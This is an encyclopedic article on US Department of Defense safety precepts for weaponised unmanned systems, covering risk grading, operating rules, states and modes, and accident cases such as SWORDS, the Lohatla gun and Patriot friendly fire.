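# Operational Safety Rules for Weaponised Unmanned Systems

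## Unmanned weapon platforms and the idea of a safety precept

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle or device that works with no operator aboard and the station from which someone controls it. Armed forces use unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines for surveillance, mine clearance and supply, and also put weapons on them. Weapons add dangers that a crew would normally catch, because nobody is aboard to notice that a gun is still loaded or to hold fire when the people being targeted have stopped fighting.

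The US Department of Defense has responded to these dangers partly with safety precepts, which are short, general rules that state a safety goal and leave the engineering to whoever builds the system. The first set appeared in the department's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), and a revised set appeared in its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). Both are guidance for the offices that develop and buy military equipment, which limits their force. Twelve of the 2021 precepts are the operating rules, which concern what people do with the system once they have it.

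### What counts as an unmanned system

In 2007 the Department of Defense defined an unmanned system as a mobile or stationary system that has no human operator aboard and is "designed to return or be recoverable". The definition also included crewed vehicles that can run wholly or partly by themselves, and unattended munitions, which are weapons that troops put in place and leave. It excluded missiles, rockets and artillery.

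The same guide identified recovery and the lack of an onboard operator as the two features that most affect how people operate these machines. A vehicle that returns may be armed, damaged or contaminated, and somebody has to approach it.

One-way attack drones fit this scheme badly. Such a drone carries a warhead to its target and destroys itself there. It flies like an unmanned aircraft, and an operator may steer it by video until the last second, but it is not designed to return. A strict reading of the 2007 definition excludes it, and it could also be excluded as a missile. Excluding it is awkward because before launch it poses much the same dangers to its crew as any other armed drone, and an operator may want to call off its attack for the same reasons.

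The 2021 glossary drops the condition about return and the exclusion of missiles, so it covers one-way drones. The design precept on safe recovery now applies only "if recovery is intended". But the new definition creates another difficulty. It describes an unmanned system as one with the subsystems it needs to operate "partially or fully independent of human command and control" within set limits, and it does not require that nobody be aboard. Taken literally, this would include a cruise missile and exclude a simple robot that a soldier steers continuously by radio. That exclusion can hardly be intended, since the accompanying operating rules provide for remote control. The sensible reading is the broad one, in which a system is unmanned if nobody is aboard, and return matters only for some of the rules.

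### How engineers grade a danger

The precepts are based on an older discipline called system safety. Its practitioners identify what could go wrong with a machine, preferably during design, judge how severe and how likely each accident would be, and reduce the risk until an authorised person accepts what remains. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, dates from 1969. Its fifth revision, MIL-STD-882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A catalogue of military standards lists an amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current.

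That amendment extended the standard to cover harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon conference presentation, that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a joint working group was considering whether to revise it, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a civilian one. The standard remains in use in the meantime.

Two of its terms recur throughout the subject. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to harm. A *mishap* is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. The harm must be unintentional, so a missile that accidentally kills a mechanic has caused a mishap, but one that kills the soldier it was aimed at has not.

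*Risk* combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense recognises four grades of severity:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
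- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

Probability runs from A (Frequent) down to E (Improbable), which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, F (Eliminated), is for hazards that no longer exist. For all other hazards, severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

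| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

In an invented example, an armed ground robot returns from patrol with a round in the chamber. The hazard is a live firing circuit close to people, and the mishap is a shot that kills the soldier unloading the gun. Because the mishap is a death, its severity is Catastrophic. If the engineers think a stray signal is likely to fire the gun at some point in one robot's life, the probability is Occasional, the code is 1C and the risk is High. Suppose they then fit a switch that physically cuts power to the firing circuit before anyone approaches, and tests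 persuade them that the chance of a shot is now less than one in a million. The code becomes 1E and the risk Medium. The risk can't go any lower while the robot brings a loaded gun back to people, because the Catastrophic row has no Low rating and level F requires removing the hazard altogether.

The matrix's labels can mislead. Medium covers both the robot that is very unlikely to kill somebody and a scratch that happens all the time. For a whole fleet, the standard defines Remote as unlikely but reasonably to be expected, so a Catastrophic hazard rated Remote may well kill someone before the last vehicle retires. Organisations can also adapt the labels. The May 2026 local rules of AEDC, an Air Force test organisation, merge Medium and Low into a single Low level, at which a squadron commander or director can approve a risk. Under those rules, the same robot with the cut-off switch would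 count as a Low risk.

How the engineers bring the number down matters as much as the number. The standard ranks the available methods from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the mishap.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

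In the Department of Defense's order of precedence for reducing risk, a cut-off switch is a third-level measure and telling soldiers to approach the robot from behind is a fifth-level one. The Department advises against relying on fifth-level measures alone for hazards that could be Catastrophic or Critical. A hazard cannot be classified as Eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive.

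A rule that people must follow while using a weapon is usually a procedure, the weakest category in this ranking, even though the accidents it guards against are among the worst. The two guides therefore treat operating rules as a possible source of design requirements. For instance, a rule against approaching a robot of unknown condition gives the designer a reason to fit an indicator that shows whether the gun is armed.

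The method is also harder to apply to software. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a mechanical switch, but according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past data. For software, engineers therefore replace probability with the degree of control the program has. If the program can cause a Catastrophic mishap and leaves no time for anyone to detect the fault and intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and also test it in depth for safety. If a person or a separate controller must complete each command, and there are also independent safeguards, they may omit the code analysis. They may also omit the design analysis if the worst outcome is only Critical.

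### States, modes and who is in control

Both guides separate a system's state from its mode because whether an armed gun is a hazard depends on what the machine is supposed to be doing. A *state* is the system's condition, such as armed, and the system can be in only one at a time. A *mode* is the kind of operation under way, such as maintenance, training, transit or an attack. A *safe state* is one whose risk is acceptable for the current mode and surroundings. For example, "weapons armed" is not a safe state in a depot, but it is during an engagement, "except to the enemy", as both guides add.

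The 2021 glossary contains a second definition of a safe state, in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. An armed system in combat never meets that definition, so any rule that requires a safe state before the crew proceeds would forbid the mission. The rules are workable only if a safe state is defined by acceptable risk.

The guides also differ in how they define who is in charge. In 2007 the Department of Defense used the term "authorized entity" for the human or machine exercising immediate control. In 2021 it separated command from control. A *command entity* is always a human, with authority to grant, transfer or withdraw control. A *control entity* is the human or software with authority to control the system at a given moment. An *operator* is a human control entity. For example, a commander may authorise a sergeant at a console to control a vehicle, later let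 navigation software drive it home, and can take control back from either.

The 2021 guide is less clear on whether software can itself hand control to other software. Its introduction allows any control entity to authorise another, but its glossary mentions only authorisation by a command entity. The glossary's version is safer for a weapon because it keeps a person involved in every transfer of control.

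Three phrases describe how much say the human has over a particular function:

- *In the loop* (semi-autonomous): the operator approves the machine's important decisions before it carries them out.
- *On the loop* (supervised autonomous): the machine goes ahead, and the operator can stop it.
- *Outside the loop* (autonomous): the machine carries out its task without needing anyone to intervene.

Under the 2021 guide, an operator is "in the loop" whether they approve a set of targets in advance or approve each decision as it comes up, so the term can cover a shot that the operator did not expect. The labels also apply to individual functions, so one vehicle may carry several at once. For example, it might steer around rocks unsupervised and still need a human decision to fire.

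### How the Pentagon made the rules

No safety precepts for unmanned systems existed before the first guide, published in June 2007. The Office of the Secretary of Defense asked government, industry and academia for help. Engineers and programme managers from the armed services, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, companies and universities formed six working groups under a steering group. They studied how forces meant to use these systems and each stage of the systems' lives, from concept to disposal. From this they listed possible mishaps and wrote precepts to prevent them.

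A separate study then examined whether the precepts merely repeated existing policy. Its staff interviewed officials and reviewed more than 115 policies, standards and other documents. They found that Department-wide and service policies both completely covered one of the 30 precepts, while 12 appeared in neither. None of the five operating rules had any basis in Department-wide policy. Two of them, on treating a system as unsafe until verified and on arming it late, had no basis in the services' own policies either, although late arming was already standard procedure for crewed aircraft.

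A team of hardware, software and safety specialists from the military departments revised the guide for 2021 to cover greater autonomy and software that learns. They kept its three classes of rules. Programme rules (programmatic safety precepts, or PSPs) are for the office that manages development. Design rules (design safety precepts, or DSPs) cover what the builder must make the system do or prevent. Operating rules (operational safety precepts, or OSPs) cover how the system is used. The 2007 guide had six programme rules, nineteen design rules and five operating rules, and the 2021 guide has nine, fifteen and twelve.

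The rules for stopping a mission show how the classes fit together. Under an operating rule, the operator should be able to abort. The operator can do this only if the builder has followed the design rule that calls for an abort function that also puts the system into a safe state. A programme rule makes the managing office responsible for ensuring that the machine cannot override an authorised human.

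The precepts are all deliberately loose. The Department defines a precept as a "nonspecific and unrestricted safety objective", so the same sentence can apply to a submarine and a quadcopter. However, two programmes can both claim to follow a precept using very different equipment, and its wording alone is not enough to determine which of them is safe.

The table gives the twelve operating rules of 2021 in shortened form.

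| Rule | What it asks | First appeared as an operating rule |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-1 | The control entity has enough mission information to operate safely. | 2007 |
| OSP-2 | Everyone treats the system as unsafe until someone can verify a safe state. | 2007 |
| OSP-3 | The control entity checks that the system is in a known and intended state before starting a task. | 2007 |
| OSP-4 | The crew loads and energises weapons as late as possible. | 2007 |
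| OSP-5 | Only authorised, qualified and trained people operate or maintain the system, using approved procedures. | 2007 |
| OSP-6 | The operator knows when autonomous behaviours are in use. | 2021 |
| OSP-7 | The operator can set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. | 2021 |
| OSP-8 | Weapons fire only with human consent, or with the control entity's consent under criteria the operator has set or verified. | 2021 |
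| OSP-9 | The operator can take control, as appropriate and feasible. | 2021 |
| OSP-10 | The operator can abort the mission, if appropriate and feasible. | 2021 |
| OSP-11 | The operator can switch off learning. | 2021 |
| OSP-12 | One operator keeps positive and active control during a handover. | 2021 |

The first five precepts date from 2007 and have changed little. The most interesting change is in OSP-3, which used to require a check for a *safe* state and now requires a check for a *known and intended* one. In 2007 the Department marked OSP-4 and OSP-5 as applying equally to crewed systems, so only the first three were specific to uncrewed ones. All three deal with missing information about what the mission requires and what condition the vehicle is in.

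Of the seven newer rules, four (OSP-7, 9, 10 and 11) describe something the operator must be able to do, and OSP-6 describes something the operator must know. The other two cover who consents to a shot and who holds the controls during a handover. Some of this was already in the 2007 guide, which had a design rule for an abort function and told programmes to work out how one controller could safely pass a system to another. The newer rules made these rules of operation in their own right.

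It is odd for an operating rule to require an ability, though. A crew can obey an instruction to load late, but it cannot obey an instruction to be able to abort if the vehicle has no abort switch, or if the switch depends on a radio link that has just failed. Designers who will never operate the system largely determine compliance with those four rules years earlier.

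## What can go wrong when an unmanned system is armed

The crew of an armed vehicle constantly check its safety without thinking of it as a procedure. They can see whether a gun is safe, hear a motor straining, and hold fire when the scene in front of them no longer matches their orders. Engineers rarely had to design these checks, so they can easily omit them when moving the same weapon to a robot.

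In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense warned programmes not to assume that a component with a good safety record in one system will be safe in another. It used a gun mount as an example. On a crewed vehicle, the operator can easily verify the mount's mechanical safety by looking at it. On an unmanned vehicle, nobody is there to look, so this check is lost even though the mount is unchanged. Designers can restore the check with a sensor that reports the position of the safety to the operator's console, but this adds new risks because the sensor can fail and the radio can deliver its report late.

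In the guide's other example, a weapon without direct human control could reach a target that is no longer hostile, when a person might have noticed the change and held fire. A correctly identified target can also become unlawful to attack within seconds. *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper (Shay, 2010), points out that soldiers may not attack even an enemy combatant who is wounded or has surrendered.

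How much judgement is lost depends on where the human is. A soldier who steers a robot from nearby and aims through its camera can still hold fire, but sees only what the camera shows. An operator on another continent also has to deal with delay. Shay calculates that video relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and that the operator's command takes as long to get back. A ground robot moving at a slow walking pace covers 18 inches in that half second. Shay's concern was a robot driving into a bomb, but the same delay would separate a target raising his hands from the robot receiving an order to stop, even if the operator reacted instantly. Having a crew on board does not guarantee better judgement, because the pilot of a fast jet may see a target for a few seconds, while a drone operator may have been watching it for hours.

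Because an unmanned vehicle has no crew aboard and fewer people work close to it, designers may also accept hydraulics, compressed gas or powerful radio emitters that they would keep away from a crew. These then endanger the people who service the vehicle or recover it after a mission.

### The two lists of mishaps

In 2007 the Department of Defense sorted the possible accidents into nine "top-level mishaps". Engineers group all the hazards that could lead to the same kind of accident under one mishap. For instance, a short circuit, a software error and a mistaken button press all belong under inadvertent firing. The term "top-level" refers to the mishap being visible at the level of the whole system, not to its importance. In 2021 the Department of Defense cut the list to five and described them as examples, in no particular order.

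| Mishap in the 2007 guide | What happened to it in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Unintended or abnormal movement | Widened to unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance |
| Inadvertent firing or release of weapons | Kept |
| Engaging or firing on unintended targets | Kept |
| Damage to the system from its own weapon | Kept |
| Injury to people | Dropped |
| Damage to equipment | Dropped |
| Damage to the environment | Dropped, with a reference to the services' own environmental policies |
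| Loss of the vehicle | Dropped |
| Collision | Kept |

The four dropped categories are all consequences, while most of those that remain are events. Under the 2007 list, an accident in which a robot's gun went off and killed a mechanic would have counted as both an inadvertent firing and an injury. The severity scale already covers death, injury, environmental harm and financial loss, so the shorter list removes some double counting. But some accidents no longer have an obvious heading. For example, chemicals on a returning vehicle could poison a recovery crew even if the vehicle had operated exactly as intended.

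Both guides also contain longer lists of safety concerns, meaning conditions that could lead to a mishap. There were 18 in 2007 and 13 in 2021. The five that disappeared were:

- losing ownership of the vehicle, because it goes out of range or the enemy takes it
- injuries caused by the vehicle's equipment
- enemy jamming or takeover
- provision for an emergency stop
- battle damage

The list changed at least once in between. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), a set of US Army conference slides, listed 12 concerns. These still included jamming and loss of ownership, but not injury to friendly troops, poor situational awareness or contamination, which the Department restored in 2021. The 2021 guide still addresses some dangers that are missing from its list. It has a separate design rule for an abort function and discusses jamming as a cyber threat.

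The Department of Defense added four "performance concerns" in 2021. A machine might behave badly because mission conditions differ from its training data. It might carry out a legitimate order in an illegal or unethical way, accept orders from someone with no authority over it, or act on criteria it derived itself. Most of these could happen without any part breaking, which makes them hard to find by the usual method of asking how each component might fail.

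### Accidental shots and wrong targets

In an inadvertent firing, the weapon fires at a moment when nobody intended it to, perhaps because of a stray signal or a short circuit. When a system engages an unintended target, a person or authorised software did command the weapon to fire, but at something else or after misidentifying the target. Either failure can kill a friendly soldier, but they require different safeguards.

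Engineers prevent accidental shots by putting barriers between the weapon and whatever could set it off. They keep power away from the firing circuit for as long as possible. The Department of Defense also recommends that a weapon fire only after it receives at least two separate messages, one to arm and then one to fire, so that a single broken wire can't fire it. Each message should come from a separate action by the controller, and they should not both originate on the vehicle that carries the weapon.

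These barriers do not prevent mistaken identification. An operator who takes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one will still send both messages in the correct order. Better information and a second person with the authority to refuse both help. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a controller asks permission to fire on a group of soldiers, and the commander recognises them as friendly and refuses. The Department also suggests time-stamping the sensor data used to select a target, which would help people notice when the data is out of date.

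The 2007 guide listed firing on an unintended target as one of nine mishaps, but none of its nineteen design rules dealt with that mishap specifically. The closest was a general rule about giving the controller enough information to operate safely. In 2021 the Department of Defense added one rule on minimising the chance of firing on friendly or unintended groups, and another that limits autonomous engagement to targets an authorised human has defined in advance.

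However, the explanation of the new rule on unintended groups still mixes two problems, accidental firing and mistaken identity. One of its examples is a training mode that disables the weapon's fire-control communications. That is a good way to prevent an accidental shot during training, but it would not stop an operator in combat from firing at a misidentified target. A programme could adopt measures like this one, record that it had followed the rule, and still have no protection against mistaken identity.

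Some accidents fit neither category well. The Department of Defense described an operator who fires a ground vehicle's machine gun believing that smoke grenades are selected, because the vehicle gives no feedback on which weapon is selected. The operator meant to fire, and perhaps in that direction, but did not mean to shoot anybody. Neither two-message firing nor perfect identification of the people in front of the vehicle would prevent this. The operator needs to see which weapon is selected before firing. This was a separate design rule in 2007, but it is not among the fifteen design rules of 2021.

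The 2007 guide also describes a test with two ground vehicles and two control stations. The controller of one vehicle did not realise that the video on the screen was coming from the other. If the vehicles had been armed, the controller could have correctly identified a target in the video and then fired the gun on their own vehicle, which was pointing somewhere else.

### How a fault becomes a shot

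Most of these accidents need several things to go wrong in sequence, and a rule can interrupt the sequence at different points. In 2007 the Department of Defense raised a case in which the radio link fails after an operator has energised an aircraft's weapons and ordered it to fire. The aircraft turns for home, the link returns on the way, and the aircraft may then carry out the order. The table extends this case into an invented accident in which it does.

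| Step | What happens | Which rule could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault | The builder reuses message-handling software from an older system, in which commands never expire. | Programme rule: the managing office assesses reused software for safety in the new system. |
| 2. Trigger | The operator energises a missile and sends the arm and fire commands. The link fails before the aircraft acts on them. | Operating rule: energising the weapon as late as possible shortens the period in which this can happen. |
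| 3. Dangerous state | The aircraft flies home with the missile energised and the fire command still waiting. | Design rule: after losing its link, the aircraft goes into a predetermined safe state and discards old commands. |
| 4. Nobody notices | The link returns near the base. The console shows the status that the operator last commanded, and the operator starts the landing. | Design rule: the console shows the actual status as well. Operating rule: the operator verifies the aircraft's state before starting a new task. |
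| 5. Mishap | The aircraft carries out the old command and the missile hits the airfield. | Operating rule: everyone treats the aircraft as unsafe and stays out of the danger area, so the missile may hurt nobody. |

Requiring two messages does not break this chain, because the operator did send both. The rule in the last row can only reduce the number of people in the missile's way, not stop the missile. The design rule at step 3 is stronger because it works even if everybody on the ground is mistaken about the aircraft.

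The same fault could also cause the other kind of mishap. Suppose the link came back after ten minutes, while the aircraft was still over the battlefield, and the enemy soldiers had surrendered by then. The operator had intended to fire at them but no longer would. An expiry time on commands protects against both outcomes, which is a good reason to look for the underlying fault before classifying an accident.

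### What the accident record covers

Apart from crashes after lost links and accidents with unarmed vehicles, there is very little public evidence of what goes wrong. The Department of Defense noted in 2007 that the services' safety centres keep accident data, and advised programmes to study it early and consider shared databases of lessons learned. But outsiders mostly have press reports, short official statements and summaries of classified documents. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) reports that the Department owned well over 20,000 unmanned vehicles, but that total includes unarmed ones, so it cannot be used to calculate an accident rate for armed ones.

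Of the three cases that come up often, only the SWORDS robot in Iraq involved an armed unmanned vehicle, and it hurt nobody. The South African anti-aircraft gun and the Patriot missile system were ground weapons with crews, so they are analogies. They are relevant because people had delegated part of the weapon's operation to machinery. Hall, an analyst for the US Joint Staff, draws a similar comparison with automatic defensive weapons, which US forces have used for decades. Hall thinks their record shows the need for safeguards against friendly fire, civilian casualties and premature use of force. All three cases date from 2003 to 2008 and don't show how often the armed drones and robots of the 2020s fail.

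### SWORDS in Iraq, 2007–2008

In June 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS ground robots to Iraq, each carrying an M249 light machine gun that a soldier controlled from a remote terminal. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said that the turret had moved without a command (Magnuson, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*). The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Senior Army leaders were unwilling to send the robots on combat missions and had them placed in fixed positions behind sandbags. An executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, wondered why the Army did not put the gun on a tripod instead.

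Some early coverage went further and said the Army had withdrawn the robots. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrected this after Fahey wrote that they were still deployed. Foster-Miller's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, also told the blog that the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one, after which the company duplicated the wiring on every circuit. A broken solder joint caused another, and the company began soldering every connection twice. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat, so the robot shut it off and slid down the hill.

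That slide shows that an automatic shutdown can be dangerous. Switching off an overheating motor protects the motor and would probably have been harmless on level ground, but on the slope it set an armed robot's chassis moving with nobody in control. Designers therefore need to consider where the vehicle will be when it switches off before they treat "off" as a safe state.

The case involved no casualties and produced no detailed official finding. Shay wrote in 2010 that the Army had never said publicly exactly what happened. In a statement quoted in the same paper, an Army project office acknowledged that "some technical issues still remain" and said that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. It remains unclear whether any robot moved by itself after certification. Black, who spoke for the company selling the robot, said none had.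 Fahey's reported remarks give no date for the movement, so the two accounts are compatible if officers still distrusted a robot whose faults the company had already repaired.

Fahey said the underlying problem was that the Army had developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request and so had not engineered it thoroughly. The Department of Defense warned in its first guide, published the same month the robots went to Iraq, that forces were rushing prototypes into the field without an effective safety programme.

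### The South African gun, October 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape. The gun was computerised but stationary, with soldiers around it.

Four days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament an account, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart. Technicians had just repaired one of them when it fired a burst of explosive shells lasting an eighth of a second. It was these soldiers' first day using live ammunition in a training exercise.

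*9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), one of the first newspaper reports, describes the gun swinging wildly and spraying hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. This contradicts Lekota's account of a burst lasting an eighth of a second, because firing 500 rounds in that time would take a rate of 4,000 rounds a second. The short burst is more likely, because Lekota spoke later and had access to the army's own information, although he was also answerable for the army.

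An emergency stop within reach might have saved lives if the gun fired for many seconds, but nobody could have reacted in time if it fired for an eighth of a second. In that case, only a safeguard fitted beforehand could have helped, such as a mechanical stop that prevents the barrels from turning towards the neighbouring guns. The Department of Defense recommends stops of this kind to keep an unmanned system from firing into its own structure.

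Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that a military board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed the accident on a mechanical failure in Gun 124, involving the selector lever for the hand motor actuator. The investigators ruled out human negligence and a software fault. If they were right, the accident shows that a weapon can kill its own side through an ordinary mechanical defect, and it is a poor example of a computer running out of control. No improvement in target recognition would have prevented it.

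Not everyone trusted the investigation when it began. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that in December 2007 a soldiers' union demanded that the army withdraw all similar weapons until independent ballistics experts had certified them. The timing of the repair gave the union some reason for concern. A repair can leave a defect without anyone having been negligent, so the finding of no negligence does not by itself rule out a connection between the repair and the accident.

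### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing Kevin Main and David Williams in the Tornado and Nathan White in the F/A-18. The units had mistaken the jets for enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot responded by attacking the Patriot's radar.

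Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot units also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign. On those figures, two of the eleven objects Patriot shot down were friendly aircraft. Both cases count as wrong-target engagements because each resulted from a misidentification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, carried out the official review. Its full report is classified, but the Board released a summary. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that Patriot had operated with too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the equipment used to tell friend from foe and the inability to combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*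 quotes the panel as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly.

Giving operators a larger role would not have been enough without better training. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for 12 years Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". An officer in that position may have the authority to overrule the machine but little basis for doing so. The Department of Defense later warned of the same danger in unmanned systems, where an operator who relies too heavily on the machine to tell friend from enemy may fire on friendly troops. Because the full report is secret, it is still hard for outsiders to judge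 how much of the blame belongs to the automation and how much to training or identification equipment.

The Tornado also had a fault. It carried equipment that was supposed to send coded signals identifying it as friendly. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that this equipment had failed, and that a power failure had also disabled the cockpit light that should have warned the crew. The two trained people aboard therefore had no sign that anything was wrong. Believing they were safe, they began a rapid descent towards their base in Kuwait when they were about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the Patriot unit.

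## Knowing what state the machine is in

The Tornado's crew thought their aircraft was identifying itself as friendly because no warning light had come on. Operators of unmanned vehicles depend on such indicators for almost everything they know about the machine, and may have no contact with it for part of a mission.

The first three operating rules deal with this lack of knowledge. Under OSP-1, whoever controls the system should have enough mission information to operate it safely. Under OSP-2, everyone treats the system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. Under OSP-3, the controller verifies the system's state before starting any task.

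### What the controller needs to see

OSP-1 calls for information about much more than the vehicle's own condition. In 2021 the Department of Defense listed the mission's objectives, the rules on when troops may use force, intelligence, weather, the distance to other forces, the status of weapons and sensors, and any known faults. In one of its examples, civilians have wandered into a convoy of robotic vehicles. The controller has to learn of this early enough to take over, so late information can be as inadequate as none. The 2007 guide advised programmes to work out in advance what information each operation requires and what the crew will do if some of it becomes unavailable.

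More information does not always help an operator. In 2007 the Department of Defense acknowledged that it had no data on how many unmanned systems one person could operate, or at what point the operator would have too much to take in. In 2021 it nevertheless advised that a controller with five aircraft should have the required status of all five on display until the mission ends.

Under DSP-3, the design rule on information and control that supports OSP-1, the console should show both the vehicle's actual status and the status the operator commanded, so that any mismatch serves as a warning. If the console shows only commanded status and an order to set a gun to "safe" never arrives, the display still reads "safe" while the gun is armed. An operator who sees "armed" on a console that shows only actual status cannot tell whether a colleague ordered it or the gun changed state by itself.

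The requirement became slightly weaker in 2021. The 2007 guide said the system should provide actual status, while the 2021 guide says it should provide "real-time" status "when requested". An operator who already believes the gun is safe has little reason to request it.

A status report is also useless if it comes from the wrong machine. In the test with two ground vehicles described earlier, the controller was commanding one vehicle while watching video from the other. The Department of Defense blamed poor checks on whether the vehicle and station were correctly paired, and a display that did not show the mismatch. Checking the commands alone would not have revealed the error, because the controller was authorised and the vehicle carried out the orders correctly. A label on the video, generated by the vehicle that sent it, could have revealed it.

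In another case from the 2007 guide, an operator had a small drone in clear view and turned it round to land. Because the drone was now flying towards the operator, left and right on the joysticks were reversed from the operator's point of view, and the drone crashed into a pond. Adequate information therefore includes how the machine will respond to the next movement of the controls.

### When "armed" is safe

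The table shows, for a hypothetical armed drone with one engine, how the same state can be safe in one mode and unsafe in another.

| Mode | Weapon armed | Engine off |
|---|---|---|
| Storage or transport | Unsafe | Safe |
| Maintenance | Unsafe | Safe |
| Start-up on the ground | Unsafe | Safe |
| Flight to the target area | Unsafe until an attack is close | Unsafe |
| Attack | Safe, in the sense of acceptable risk | Unsafe |
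| Recovery after landing | Unsafe | Safe |

Designers can't treat "off" as the safe setting for everything. As the "Engine off" column shows, shutting off the engine protects a mechanic in the hangar but destroys the aircraft in flight.

Another design rule (DSP-7) builds these distinctions into the machine. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 version, a vehicle should start up in a known, confirmed safe state, with its propulsion off and its weapons disabled. If it reports an unsafe state during start-up, it should revert to a safe one and alert the operator. It should also reject any command that is invalid in its current state, and the console should report the rejection immediately. The 2007 guide gives the example of an order to arm a weapon during maintenance, which a safety lock should block.

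Data left over from one mode can make the next one dangerous. The 2007 guide warns that software must clear its registers (small stores of working data) when it changes from training to real operation. Otherwise, invalid target tracks could remain in the weapon control system, and a live weapon could be aimed at a target that existed only in an exercise.

Normally the system should be in a verifiable safe state before it changes mode. Both guides allow an exception if the new mode is "safer" in the circumstances, which is sensible because an operator who has lost track of a weapon's state should be able to order it into a safe state at once. But choosing the safer mode requires information about the circumstances, whether a person or software makes the choice. For example, a flight computer that restarts in mid-air must not run its ground start-up routine and cut the engine. Restarting functions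 individually, as the guides suggest, would reduce this danger.

### From "safe" to "known and intended"

In 2021, OSP-3 changed from verifying a *safe* state to verifying a *known and intended* one, which catches states that are safe but unintended. For example, a robot left in training mode with its gun disabled would pass a check for safety, but soldiers relying on the gun would discover the mistake under fire.

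The change also allows for hazardous work. A robot carrying an unexploded shell away from a road is not safe in the everyday sense, but its operator knows what it is holding and intends to move it.

The new sentence alone would permit a state that is known and intended but reckless. For example, an operator may know that a gun is loaded and still mean to drive the robot into a workshop full of people. However, the Department of Defense kept a line in its explanation requiring the system to be in a safe state before it performs operations. The two requirements are compatible if "safe" means acceptable risk in the current mode. A crew should therefore check both, and a programme that copies only the new sentence into its manuals will omit the requirement for a safe state.

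An aircraft standing still on a runway can pass a safety check even when it is about to do something nobody wants. In a case from the 2007 guide, an unmanned aircraft had just landed when it accelerated towards a point on its programmed route. The operator did not know that the mission plan set a taxi speed of 130 knots (about 240 km/h) there. The aircraft could not make the turn, ran off the runway and was extensively damaged. Software had automatically generated the plan in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation, without an overview to help the operator interpret it.

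The guide does not name the aircraft, but the case closely matches an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, at Edwards Air Force Base on 6 December 1999. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* gives the speed as 155 knots and the damage as $5.3 million. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that the aircraft had stopped fully before it suddenly accelerated.

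*Innovative Development*, a study of the test programme by the research organisation RAND, explains how the bad command got through. The aircraft was returning early on a contingency plan because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. Congestion at the base then forced it on to a secondary plan, whose taxi commands nobody had validated. Planning a single mission took weeks or months, and staff were working on five or more missions at a time. The Air Force squadron helping with the tests said afterwards that it had expected the planning process to break down.

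Showing actual status beside commanded status would not have prevented this accident, because the aircraft was doing what its plan commanded. A simple test of whether the command was valid would not have prevented it either, because under the 2007 guide a vehicle ordered off a cliff will comply if its designers defined that order as valid. A maximum taxiing speed, enforced by the aircraft, would probably have prevented the accident. A readable plan might also have prevented it, provided that the crew counted the next programmed action as part of the state they had to verify. The design rule on information supports this broader definition of state, since it includes confirming mission settings entered in advance.

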